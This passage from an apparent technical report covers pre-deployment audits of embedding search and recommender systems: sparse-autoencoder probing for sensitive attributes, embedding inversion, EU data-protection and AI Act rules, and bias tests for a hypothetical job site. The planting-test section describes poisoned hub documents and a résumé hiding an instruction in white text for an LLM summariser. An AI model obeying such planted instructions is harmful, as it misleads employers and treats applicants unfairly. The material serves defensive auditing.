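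To test whether the six latents encode users' gender, an auditor needs users who have stated it. The auditor can compare how strongly the latents activate for men and women, and measure the balanced accuracy of a probe trained on them alone. If the latents do predict gender, the auditor can then change them for men and women with similar histories and check whether their recommendations become more alike.

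### Easier to find and easier to remove?

Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes it easier to infer sensitive facts such as recent life events. Anyone with the user vectors and the histories of some example users can make these inferences. The histories are needed only to name the latents, so if the SAE and its list of names leak along with the vectors, a thief can search for new parents without seeing any purchases. A company that audits its embeddings this way should protect the list of names as carefully as the vectors.

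They also argue that a list of named latents makes it possible to detect sensitive directions and exclude or delete them, which they say can't be done with an ordinary dense embedding. That claim is too strong, since iterative nullspace projection and LEACE do this for dense embeddings, though both methods need labels.

The study didn't test removal, but deleting one latent probably wouldn't be enough. An average search in the study used about 14 latents, so deleting only the one named "new parents" might leave much of the signal in others. Excluding a latent from the search tool protects even less, because the vectors stay the same and anyone who has them can train another SAE.

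The method of deletion also affects how much bias is removed. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods on models that match images with text. The usual method changes the activations of the chosen latents and rebuilds the vector. The paper's alternative takes the weights that the SAE uses to detect those latents and removes the matching directions from the original embedding. The alternative did up to 3.2 times better on measures of fairness. The study didn't cover recommenders, so builders who want to remove an attribute from user vectors should try both methods and train a new probe on the results.

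## Whether decomposition would expose the risks before deployment

Kozaczuk and colleagues argue that named latents let builders detect sensitive directions in an embedding. If latents also revealed text leakage and planted documents, a builder could train one sparse autoencoder (SAE), read through its latents and fix the problems before launch. Researchers have tested this idea fairly thoroughly for sensitive attributes, with mixed results, but hardly at all for the other two risks. For each risk, an auditor needs to know how often a real problem would be missing from the list of latents, and readable names don't provide that information.

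### When labels exist, an ordinary probe does as well

SAEs would clearly help with sensitive attributes if a probe trained on latents found attributes that a probe trained on the original vectors missed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a historical figure is male. They used vectors from inside language models rather than search embeddings, but many current retrievers are language models adapted for search.

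For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods trained on the original vectors, including a linear probe and a small neural network. They then simulated someone who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, this person would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and would have done slightly worse on average than without SAEs.

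Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help more when examples were few, classes were very unequal in size or some labels were wrong. They found no average improvement in any of these conditions. An earlier study reported an advantage for SAE probes, but it combined latents from all the tokens in a text and compared them with a weak baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined latents this way, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. Against a stronger baseline that also used all the tokens, they won on only 8.7%.

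SAE probes also generalized worse to unfamiliar text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French. The latent didn't activate on the French phrase. An auditor of a multilingual search engine who tested a "pregnancy" latent only in English could miss a similar failure in other languages.

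*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a comparison that supports the same conclusion. One study added a direction to make a language model answer in a chosen language. The direction scored 84.5 when computed from the original vectors and 42.3 when computed from SAE latents. The two directions were applied at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. Still, an auditor who has labels has little reason to replace an ordinary probe with an SAE.

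### One latent or many

An SAE could still help explain what a probe has found, especially if each attribute had its own latent. Studies of voice and image models suggest this happens only sometimes.

Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, used recordings of calls to a customer support centre. Their encoder turned each recording into 192 numbers describing the speaker's voice. One of the 200 latents in an SAE responded to Spanish. Of the recordings that activated it, 99.2% were in Spanish, and it was active for 95.5% of the Spanish recordings. Most of the English recordings that activated it seemed to come from native Spanish speakers, so the latent partly tracked who was speaking as well as the language.

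With 300 latents, the Spanish latent split into one for women and one for men. An auditor who tested only the stronger of the two would have found about 70% of the Spanish recordings, which is the share of women among the Spanish speakers in the test, and missed most of the men.

None of the SAEs had a latent for English. Most of the training recordings were in English, and Pluth and colleagues suggest that English therefore served as the default, and the SAEs had latents only for departures from it. Similarly, an SAE trained mostly on biographies of men might have a latent for women but none for men. An auditor who searched the latents' names for "men" would find nothing, even though the embeddings distinguished men from women.

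The image study, *SEM*, used CLIP, a model that places images and text in one space. The test data were sentences such as "A photo of a female accountant", covering 100 professions with two genders or seven races. Linear probes on the SAE's latents recovered gender and race almost perfectly, with accuracies of at least 99.6%, so the attributes were clearly still there. A second test measured how far they were mixed up with profession:

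1. Train a probe to predict the profession, which gives each sentence 100 scores, one per profession.
2. Freeze that probe and discard everything except its scores.
3. Train another probe to predict gender or race from the scores alone.

If the profession scores contained no information about gender, the last probe would be right half the time. The table shows its accuracy for two versions of CLIP.

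| CLIP version | Attribute | Chance | From original embeddings | From SAE latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | Gender | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.800 |
| ViT-B/16 | Race | 0.143 | 0.957 | 0.755 |
| ViT-L/14 | Gender | 0.500 | 0.852 | 0.748 |
| ViT-L/14 | Race | 0.143 | 0.949 | 0.710 |

The latents separate these attributes from profession better than the original embeddings do, but all four accuracies are still far above chance. The sentences also state gender or race outright, which probably makes separation easier than it would be for real biographies.

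The same study tried to reduce bias by adjusting SAE latents. With the smaller model, this lowered a measure of gender skew in image searches based on stereotypes from 0.314 to 0.240. Projecting the gender directions out of the original embedding lowered it further, to 0.188. Adjusting the latents kept search results more relevant, with a precision of 0.728 on searches for hair colour, compared with 0.659 for the projection. An auditor who adjusted latents and saw little change in the skew therefore couldn't conclude that gender had little effect on the results.

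Lamsiyah and colleagues describe absorption, another way an audit can miss an attribute. A specialised latent can encode some of the information that a broader latent would otherwise encode. For example, a latent for nuns might also encode that a text is about a woman, so the general "women" latent would stay inactive for texts about nuns. An inactive latent is therefore not evidence that the embedding lacks the attribute.

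### An attribute that no latent contains

An attribute can also be missing from the latents because an SAE reconstructs only part of each embedding. A small calculation shows how much information the unreconstructed part could contain.

Suppose embeddings of 768 numbers have a total variance of 1, and two equally large groups differ along one direction. The difference between the groups accounts for 1% of the variance, and the other 99% is spread evenly over all 768 directions. If the group averages lie at a distance $m$ on either side of the midpoint, their difference contributes $m^2$ to the variance. So $m$ = √0.01 = 0.1, and the averages are 0.2 apart. Within each group, the standard deviation along this direction is

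$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.99}{768}} \approx 0.036$$

A probe that divides the groups at the midpoint misclassifies someone only when their value is more than 0.1, or 2.8 standard deviations, from their group's average toward the other group. If the values follow a bell curve, the probe is right 99.7% of the time.

The most readable SAE that Park and colleagues trained had a reconstruction error of 19%. The attribute's direction accounts for about 1.1% of the variance, so an SAE could omit that direction entirely and still have an error of 19%. None of the SAE's latents would then reveal an attribute that a simple probe can predict almost perfectly.

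This shows only that the decomposition could miss an attribute. Training would favor learning a latent for one this strong, because it could reduce the error by a full percentage point. By comparison, when Park and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 48, the error fell by three points, or about 0.2 points per extra latent.

Smaller groups are easier to overlook. If one group contains only 5% of people and the averages are still 0.2 apart, the difference accounts for 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.2² = 0.0019, or about 0.2% of the variance. A probe with its threshold at the midpoint still classifies 99.7% of each group correctly. A rare illness could therefore be easy to read from the vectors even if it barely affects the reconstruction error.

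Auditors can address this by splitting each embedding $x$ into the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the leftover $e = x - \hat{x}$, and training a separate probe on each. If the SAE has dropped the attribute, the reconstruction probe will perform at chance and the leftover probe will do well. If the reconstruction probe does well, the auditor can look for the latents responsible. If both probes do well, those latents contain only part of the signal.

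Keeping the leftover matters when changing latents too. If an auditor changes some activations from $z_i$ to $z'_i$ and then uses the rebuilt vector, the results may change just because the leftover is gone. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original vector:

$$x' = x + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. If no activation changes, $x'$ equals $x$, so the ranking stays the same.

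However, probing the leftover requires labels, so if an attribute lies in the leftover and nobody has thought of it, neither the latents nor a probe will reveal it.

### Do latents correspond to real concepts?

There is also evidence that SAEs can score well on standard tests without finding the concepts a model uses.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial vectors whose contents they knew. Each vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 concepts drawn from a list of 3,200. They trained four types of SAE and gave each the right dictionary size and number of active latents.

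When all concepts were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. One of these types, which selects the highest activations across a batch, had a latent with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 concepts. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every vector, recovered 99.9% of the concepts.

The team then varied how common the concepts were, from about 3 in a million vectors to about 6 in a hundred. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but the fixed-number type recovered 43% of the concepts and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. In an audit, broad topics would therefore be easier to find than rare illnesses or small religious groups.

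Nobody knows the right number of active latents for real embeddings, so choosing the fixed-number type doesn't solve the problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test in which that type's recovery fell from 98.4% with 20 active latents to 23.4% with 50. Park and colleagues selected latents across a batch and *SEM* used a nested SAE, and both types did badly in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

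Real models have no list of true concepts to check SAEs against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones. In one version, the directions of the latents were random and stayed fixed during training. In a less restricted version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table shows the main comparison, on vectors from the language model Gemma 2 2B.

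| Test | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a latent's name which texts activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damning than they look. The 0.79 comes from the milder version, which leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a concept unrelated to that starting point. That is far more than chance would produce, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space rarely have a cosine above 0.1. Completely random directions also did much worse on two of the tests, explaining 0.58 of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 at changing facts.

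But in one comparison, random directions detected concepts with a single latent as accurately as trained ones (0.70 for both). The SAEs had 73,728 latents, so some will match almost any concept by chance. A latent that correlates with gender is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated gender. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

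Kozaczuk and colleagues tested the milder baseline on artificial shoppers whose true interests they knew. It did about as well as the trained SAE only when the embeddings had few dimensions. The SAE had 300 latents, which is about 19 per dimension for 16-dimensional embeddings and about two for 128-dimensional ones. This suggests that the criticism applies mainly to SAEs with far more latents than embedding dimensions.

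That reply is more convincing for recommenders than for text search. Kozaczuk and colleagues used four latents per dimension in the SAEs they trained on data from real customers and film viewers, but they didn't run the random baseline on those SAEs. Park and colleagues' SAE for text search had 32 latents per dimension, the same ratio as in Korznikov and colleagues' tests. Nobody appears to have run the random baseline on a text retriever's embeddings.

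### Concepts that shrink or vanish

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for SAEs to miss concepts. It proves that a simplified SAE generally weakens or loses concepts unless each vector contains very few of them.

One of their examples reuses the earlier arrangement of three concepts in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A text that contains the concepts at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 has the vector (0.3, 0.17). Its dot products with the three directions are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The SAE sets negative values to zero, so it lists only the first concept, at less than half its true strength.

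The reconstruction is (0.3, 0), and the leftover is (0, 0.17). The leftover points towards the second concept and away from the third, so a probe on it could still detect that the text has more of the second. The missed-attribute calculation had the same pattern, and the same remedy works here.

In another example, the second and third of three concepts have opposite directions, so they mostly cancel out in the embedding. Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the weakest concept look like the strongest. The embedding itself has lost the information, so a retriever or a thief couldn't recover the full strengths of those two concepts from this vector either. For an audit of what the embedding reveals, this error matters less than one that leaves a readable signal in the leftover.

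Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in training to the entries that mix the most concepts, and report that this makes latents clearer. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the theory may not apply fully to real models, because it describes an idealised SAE whose detection weights are the same as its latents' directions.

### Finding attributes that nobody thought to test

The best argument for SAEs is still that they can suggest attributes without labels, such as a recent house move, which an auditor probing only for gender and age would miss.

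Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, and unexpectedly found that a latent for full stops and other punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. The machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, so a probe could succeed without detecting anything else about the writing. The team later reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most. But a probe combines everything it uses into one score, while latents can show several separate differences at once.

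A latent's name can mislead an auditor in this kind of search. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic name was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an auditor looking for nationality would have skipped it. Another latent, named for strings of numbers, distinguished headlines from the Obama presidency with an AUC of 0.782, apparently because of an accidental pattern. An auditor should therefore read examples that activate a latent as well as its name.

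The voice study is discouraging. Pluth and colleagues first listened to recordings that activated the same latent, but usually couldn't hear what the recordings had in common. They found the latents for Spanish and for hold music only by using labelled recordings. Purchases are easier to interpret. For groups such as pet owners, Kozaczuk and colleagues found that the SAE used 1.14 latents per distinct concept, compared with 2.82 clusters for K-means, so an auditor would have fewer near-duplicates to read.

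An SAE is most useful for suggesting what to test next. If a latent seems to track new parents, the auditor can collect labels from a few hundred people and train an ordinary probe to check. If no latent seems sensitive, the auditor has learned much less, because the attribute may be split across several latents, absorbed into another latent, mislabeled, or left in the part of the embedding that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

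### Leakage of text

Decomposition would expose the risk of text leakage only if the latents predicted which names, numbers and diagnoses an attacker could recover from a vector. No published study appears to have tested whether they do.

Decomposition may not expose these risks well, because latents mostly represent words and topics that recur in many texts, while the most damaging detail may occur in only one. A latent for patients' names could show that a hospital note contains a name, but not whether an inversion attack would recover "Rhona Arntson" from the note's vector. The information that distinguishes one surname from another may also lie in the part of the vector that the latents don't capture, which a thief would still have.

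An auditor could test whether the latents contain a particular name by training one inversion attack on the original vectors and another on the vectors rebuilt from the latents. If only the first attack recovers the name, the latents probably don't contain it.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* provides the closest evidence, though it proposes selective noise that doesn't rely on an SAE. On one collection of sentences, this noise cut the study's measure of leakage from 60% to 19%. The embeddings also stayed more useful, scoring 65% on a later task, compared with 60% under two less selective kinds of noise. So we can locate some of the vector entries that reveal a known kind of secret, but an SAE was supposed to work without anyone choosing the secret first.

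For now, an auditor can use latents to choose which texts to attack first, such as those that activate medical latents, but can learn what leaks only by running the attack.

### Planted documents

No published study appears to have tested an SAE on poisoned documents in a retriever. Such a study would have to show that planted documents activate unusual combinations of latents or have unusually large reconstruction errors, and that genuine documents rarely do.

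An SAE's reconstruction error might expose a hub document aimed at all queries. Suppose the document's vector is an equal mixture of 100 topics, each with its own latent, and the latents' directions are at right angles. An SAE that keeps 32 latents would capture 32% of the vector's squared length and miss the other 68%, compared with the 19% that Park and colleagues' SAE misses on average. Real topics overlap, so the difference would probably be smaller. Counting how often each document appears in search results already finds such hubs without an SAE.

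A simple count misses hubs aimed at one topic, but an SAE may not distinguish them from normal documents either. A document planted for questions about vaccines needs to activate only the latents that genuine articles about vaccines activate. If it is a fluent article with a false claim, it could activate the same latents as an accurate article.

The closest research addresses later stages of retrieval-augmented generation. *The Mechanics of Interference*, by Giannetti, Trappolini and colleagues, uses SAEs inside the language model that writes the answer. Documents that are on topic but wrong can mislead such models, and the method adjusts the model's latents to correct this. It could make answers more reliable, but it doesn't search the collection for planted documents.

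Two other defences use a model's internal activations to detect poisoning. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from a reranker to judge whether the retrieved text is poisoned and which chunks are suspicious. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues) uses activations from the language model that writes the answer. Both models process the question together with the retrieved text, so their activations can reflect a mismatch between the two. The success of these defences doesn't show that poisoning can also be detected from a document's stored vector, which is computed without the question.

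### Documents that arrive after launch

Even an SAE that recognised planted documents perfectly would find only those already in the collection. Before launch, it can learn only from the encoder and the texts or users available at the time. Pluth and colleagues didn't expect a latent for French, because their training recordings weren't known to include French speakers. An attacker who writes about a new subject after launch might likewise produce a document for which the SAE has no suitable latent.

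An early scan could still reveal weaknesses in the embedding space. An auditor could compute the average dot product between each latent's direction and the embeddings of logged queries. If the average is high, adding that latent to a document would tend to raise the document's score for many searches, which an attacker might exploit. Nobody appears to have tested whether a high average predicts successful attacks.

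The SAE could also keep running after launch and flag new documents that differ from those it was trained on. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies SAEs to this general problem and distinguishes inputs that belong to new categories from inputs that only look different. For a search engine, articles about a newly discovered disease might belong to a new category, while articles about a familiar subject in an unfamiliar style might only look different.

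Both kinds can be harmless, so a person would have to review the flagged documents. A false answer about a familiar subject in an ordinary style might not be flagged at all. The builders would also have to retrain the SAE and rename its latents whenever they retrained the encoder, because the old directions may no longer mean the same thing. Small edits to an input can change which latents are active, so a running check may miss a document written to avoid it.

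## Carrying out an audit before deployment

The tests an auditor can run depend on their access. Someone who can only type queries can compare the results but can't probe a user embedding. Even a developer who holds every vector needs true labels for some users to measure how well a probe detects an attribute.

### Who can run which test

| Access | Tests it allows | Who usually has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
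| Search box and results | Paired queries, small control edits, identifying the encoder | Anyone |
| Embeddings of any text the tester submits | Paired documents, probes on test texts, training an inversion attack | Customers of an embedding service, or anyone if the encoder is public |
| Stored vectors | Inversion and matching on the real data, sparse autoencoders | The company that runs the system, and its hosting provider |
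| A copy of the collection that the tester can change | Planted documents, hub counts over thousands of queries | The company that runs the system |
| Encoder weights | Poisoning attacks that use gradients, tracing an attribute inside the encoder, retraining | The encoder's developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Labels for users | Probes on user embeddings, comparing real users' results | Whoever the users have told |

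An outside auditor can show that two groups get different results but usually can't find the cause. If the encoder is public and the auditor can identify it, they can also run inversion and probing on test texts.

A customer of an embedding service can embed test documents, as Seshadri and colleagues did with résumés. The customer can edit the finished vectors or switch suppliers, but can't retrain the encoder. The developer can run every test in the table except those that need labels users haven't given.

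### Setting up the case

A hypothetical job site lets people search for vacancies and employers search for résumés. It buys a text encoder for vacancies, résumés and typed queries, and sends the texts to the supplier over the internet. It also trains its own encoder to turn each member's clicks and applications into a user embedding, so it is a customer for the first encoder and the developer of the second. A language model summarises the top résumés for employers.

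The auditor first records the version of each model, the similarity measure, the number of results shown and the date of the collection. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether the findings still apply.

The next step is to choose which attributes to test for. Gender, age, ethnic origin, disability, parenthood, religion and trade union membership all matter in hiring and can show up in the data. A résumé may mention parental leave or a post as a union representative. Someone who applies only for jobs with step-free access may reveal a disability without mentioning it.

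### Labels the service may not be free to collect

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits using "special categories" of personal data, with exceptions such as explicit consent. These categories include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, union membership, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age aren't special categories, so the service needs only an ordinary legal basis to ask about them.

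The GDPR's prohibition on processing special categories of personal data applies even when an attribute is inferred. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, including their partners' names, for publication online. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2022 that publishing data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation counts as processing a special category. Religion labels that a language model infers from résumés probably count as special-category data too. A user embedding might also count if a probe can predict religion from it, although the Court didn't consider embeddings or decide how accurate an inference has to be.

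Anti-discrimination law gives companies a reason to test for bias, but data protection law restricts the data they need to do so. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets companies use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. Van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024) examines the original version of this exception, which covered only the providers (roughly, the developers) of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to companies that use such systems, and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. The European Commission had proposed a looser necessity test, but lawmakers kept the strict one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

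The conditions in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* affect how the service can run its audit:

- It must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be effective. Tests with invented résumés therefore come first.
- It may not pass the sensitive data to other parties or let them see it.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. A later audit may therefore need new labels.
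- It must record why it needed the data.

The exception covers only bias. A probe that measures how much stolen vectors would reveal about members' religion is a privacy test, so the service may need explicit consent for it.

Each source of labels introduces its own error:

| Source | Main error | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented résumés and histories | They contain only the clues their writer thought of | Compare them with volunteers' real ones |
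| Volunteers | People who disclose an attribute may be easier to detect than people who don't | Compare how often both groups' résumés show it |
| Public data | People with public profiles may have different jobs and ages from other members | Repeat the test on volunteers |
| Inferred labels | The labels may rely on the same clues as the probe | Compare them with what volunteers say about themselves |
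| Trusted third party | Some labels may end up attached to the wrong person's vector | Include test accounts with known labels |

Relying on volunteers can cause a large error. Suppose 60% of disabled volunteers have résumés that show their disability, but only 10% of other disabled members do. A probe that detects exactly the people whose résumés show a disability would find 60% of the disabled volunteers and 10% of the rest. If the service tested only volunteers, it would overestimate how many of its disabled members the vectors expose.

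The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data, with an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves, such as a religion stated on an open profile. The exception doesn't cover a label that the auditor deduces from someone's public list of friends.

A trusted third party, such as a university, can collect labels from members who consent. The service sends the third party those members' vectors under code numbers. The third party trains the probe and returns only the accuracy for each group, so the service never sees the labels. Because Article 4a doesn't let a company share sensitive data with other parties, the arrangement should be based on the members' explicit consent, which should also cover the transfer of their vectors.

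Matching errors make a leak look smaller, just as wrong proxy labels do. If a tenth of the labels belong to random other people, a probe whose true accuracy is 90% on each of two equal groups will appear to be only 86% accurate (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5).

### Paired queries, résumés and histories

The service can run these tests on invented data. Each pair of typed queries should describe the same need, as in "bookkeeper job, returning after a year of parental leave" and "bookkeeper job, returning after a year abroad". The auditor compares the average advertised salary and the share of senior posts in each query's top ten results, which search-quality scores don't measure. "Office job with wheelchair access" should return different vacancies from "office job", so the auditor checks whether its results are accessible, not whether the two sets match.

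To test the effect of language, the auditor can ask people who speak English as a second language to describe the job they want, and have an editor correct only the grammar. The system should rank the same suitable vacancy about equally high for both versions.

Résumé tests swap the names on résumés between groups, and use name swaps within the same group and formatting edits as controls. Suppose that 26% of the top-ranked résumés drop out of the top results when men's names are replaced with women's, and 18% drop out when women's names are replaced with men's. With 1,000 résumés tested in each direction, the difference of 8 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 to 11.6 points.

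The service should decide in advance how large a difference it will accept, say 5 percentage points, and release the system only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If it blocked release only for statistically significant differences, almost any system could pass a test with too few résumés. If 20% of résumés drop out in each direction, the service needs about 500 résumés per direction to pass. It needs more if many résumés compete for the same vacancies, because their results aren't independent.

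To test user embeddings, the auditor writes pairs of click histories. Both might contain 50 clicks on accounting jobs, but one adds three clicks on vacancies at Islamic charities and the other adds three on vacancies at environmental charities. The resulting recommendations may reasonably include different charity vacancies, but the accounting vacancies shouldn't differ in salary or seniority. The auditor should repeat this test on several copies of the user encoder trained with different random seeds.

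### Attacking the vectors and the collection

To test inversion, the auditor embeds invented résumés, cut to the lengths the service stores, and counts the names, employers and illnesses that an attack recovers. Vacancies are public, so the auditor should also try to match their vectors to a list of them. If this works, an employer who knew a few of an employee's past applications might be able to find that person's record, as with film ratings, and learn that they want to leave.

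The planting tests need a copy of the collection that no real member searches and whose logs don't feed into training. The auditor adds:

1. A vacancy whose text an attack program has adjusted to match as many queries as possible. The service doesn't have the text encoder's weights, so the program has to work by submitting texts, as Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack on an OpenAI encoder did.
2. A similar vacancy aimed only at nursing jobs, since a hub on one topic can escape an overall count.
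3. A fluent but fake vacancy that asks applicants to pay a fee, to test the service's fraud check.
4. A résumé with a harmless instruction in white text on a white background, such as to end the summary with the word "lantern".
5. A résumé containing an invented word, stored in one employer's private area. The auditor then searches for that word from another employer's account.

The first example in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, security guidance from the community organisation OWASP, is a résumé with hidden text that tells a language model to recommend the candidate. OWASP advises using text extraction tools that detect hidden text. The auditor should test the instruction in hidden text and also in ordinary visible text, which those tools wouldn't flag.

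### Deciding on release, and testing again

No law or standard sets pass marks for these tests, so the service has to choose its own. These are examples:

| Test | Result that blocks release |
| --- | --- |
| Name swaps | The confidence interval extends beyond 5 points in either direction |
| Paired queries and histories | The average salary in the results could differ by more than 2% |
| Inversion and matching | An attack recovers names or applications from vectors that the service plans to share as anonymous data |
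| Vacancies aimed at many queries or at nursing | One reaches the top ten for more than 1% of its target queries |
| Fake vacancy | The fraud check lets it through |
| Hidden or visible instruction | The language model follows it even once |
| Search from another employer's account | The private résumé appears even once |

A successful probe isn't on this list because a recommender needs members' work histories, and those alone may predict gender quite well. After such a finding, the service should restrict access to the vectors and check the paired histories carefully. Likewise, successful inversion doesn't rule out an encoder if the service protects the vectors as well as it protects the résumés.

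Even if the language model ignores the instruction in all 300 attempts, it could still follow about 1% of such instructions after deployment.

If the supplier changes the text encoder, the service has to re-embed its collection and repeat every test that uses text vectors, with newly trained probes and inversion attacks. The supplier might not announce a change, but the service can check for one by embedding the same hundred texts every week and comparing the vectors with the saved ones. Retraining the user encoder requires new probes, paired histories and matching tests. A large batch of new vacancies or résumés can change which documents rank first, so the service should repeat the paired queries, name swaps, hub counts and planting tests. If the language model or prompt changes, the service has to test the instructions again and recheck the summaries for bias.

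### What EU law and security guidance cover

| Rule or guidance | Applies to | Covers embeddings? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act: risk assessment and audits | Very large platforms and search engines | Only as a possible cause of harm |
| Digital Services Act: researchers' access | Very large platforms and search engines | Possibly, if researchers request them |
| GDPR | Anyone who processes personal data | Yes, if they relate to an identifiable person |
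| AI Act: security of high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Yes, as a target of attacks |
| OWASP entry | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Yes, but not unequal treatment |

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. LinkedIn qualifies, but a smaller job-search service wouldn't. These companies must assess systemic risks, such as harm to fundamental rights or elections, every year and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider how their recommenders contribute. Because the DSA defines the risks by their effects on people and society, a company could assess them without probing its embeddings.

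The companies must also have an independent audit every year, according to the Council of the EU. The auditor checks whether the company meets its obligations and gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. EUR-Lex states that the company must publish the report within three months. Auditors have a right to the relevant data, which could include embeddings, but a positive opinion doesn't mean that anyone tested the embeddings.

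*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to obtain data. They can ask a platform for publicly accessible data or, if a regulator vets them, request data that only the platform holds. Vetted requests must be limited in scope, and necessary and proportionate to the research. The European Commission's detailed rules for them, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, came into force in October 2025.

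User embeddings could meet these conditions, but researchers have to specify the data they want, which can be difficult, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*. An outsider may not know which embeddings a platform stores. *Data Access for Recommender Systems Research* (Vinagre, Porcaro and colleagues, 2025) offers a tutorial on making such requests. This route is for studying platforms that people already use, so it can't replace a test before launch.

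The GDPR covers stored vectors more directly, but whether it applies depends partly on who holds them. In case C-413/23 P, an EU agency had sent comments from bank shareholders and creditors to a consultancy, with codes in place of names. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that such pseudonymised data can be personal for the agency, which can link the codes to people, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

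An inversion test has legal consequences. If a hosting company receives only coded résumé vectors but could recover names from them, it probably has the means to identify people. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the vectors are anonymous to the host, because a better attack may appear later. The text encoder's supplier is in a different position because it receives the full résumés to embed them.

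Lawmakers may change these rules. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to narrow the definition of personal data. EU governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add a provision on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A September draft would have stated that pseudonymised data aren't personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament settles its position, so the service should plan around the current law.

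The AI Act's high-risk list includes employment, as Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. A tool that ranks job applicants would probably be on it, and the obligations for such systems apply from 2 December 2027. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their results, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. A planted résumé could count as an input designed to cause a mistake, and inversion as an attack on confidentiality.

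OWASP's guidance is the most specific about embeddings. It covers unauthorised access, leaks between customers who share a database, inversion, poisoning, and unwanted changes in a language model's behaviour. It recommends access controls, checks on the sources of documents, reviews of combined data, and logs of what the system retrieves. But it sets no limit on how much text an attack may recover, and it has no test for whether men and women get different results, so a service could follow all of it and still fail the name swaps.

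OWASP's 2026 Top 10 ranks these weaknesses ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. They ranked eighth in 2025, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the scope of the entry hasn't changed. The ranking relies mainly on a community vote, so it is a poor guide to the risk in any particular system.

### Audits with inside access

No published independent audit appears to have tested the embeddings of a live recommender or search engine for sensitive attributes, inversion and planted documents. The closest studies are by companies examining their own data, and each covers only part of such an audit.

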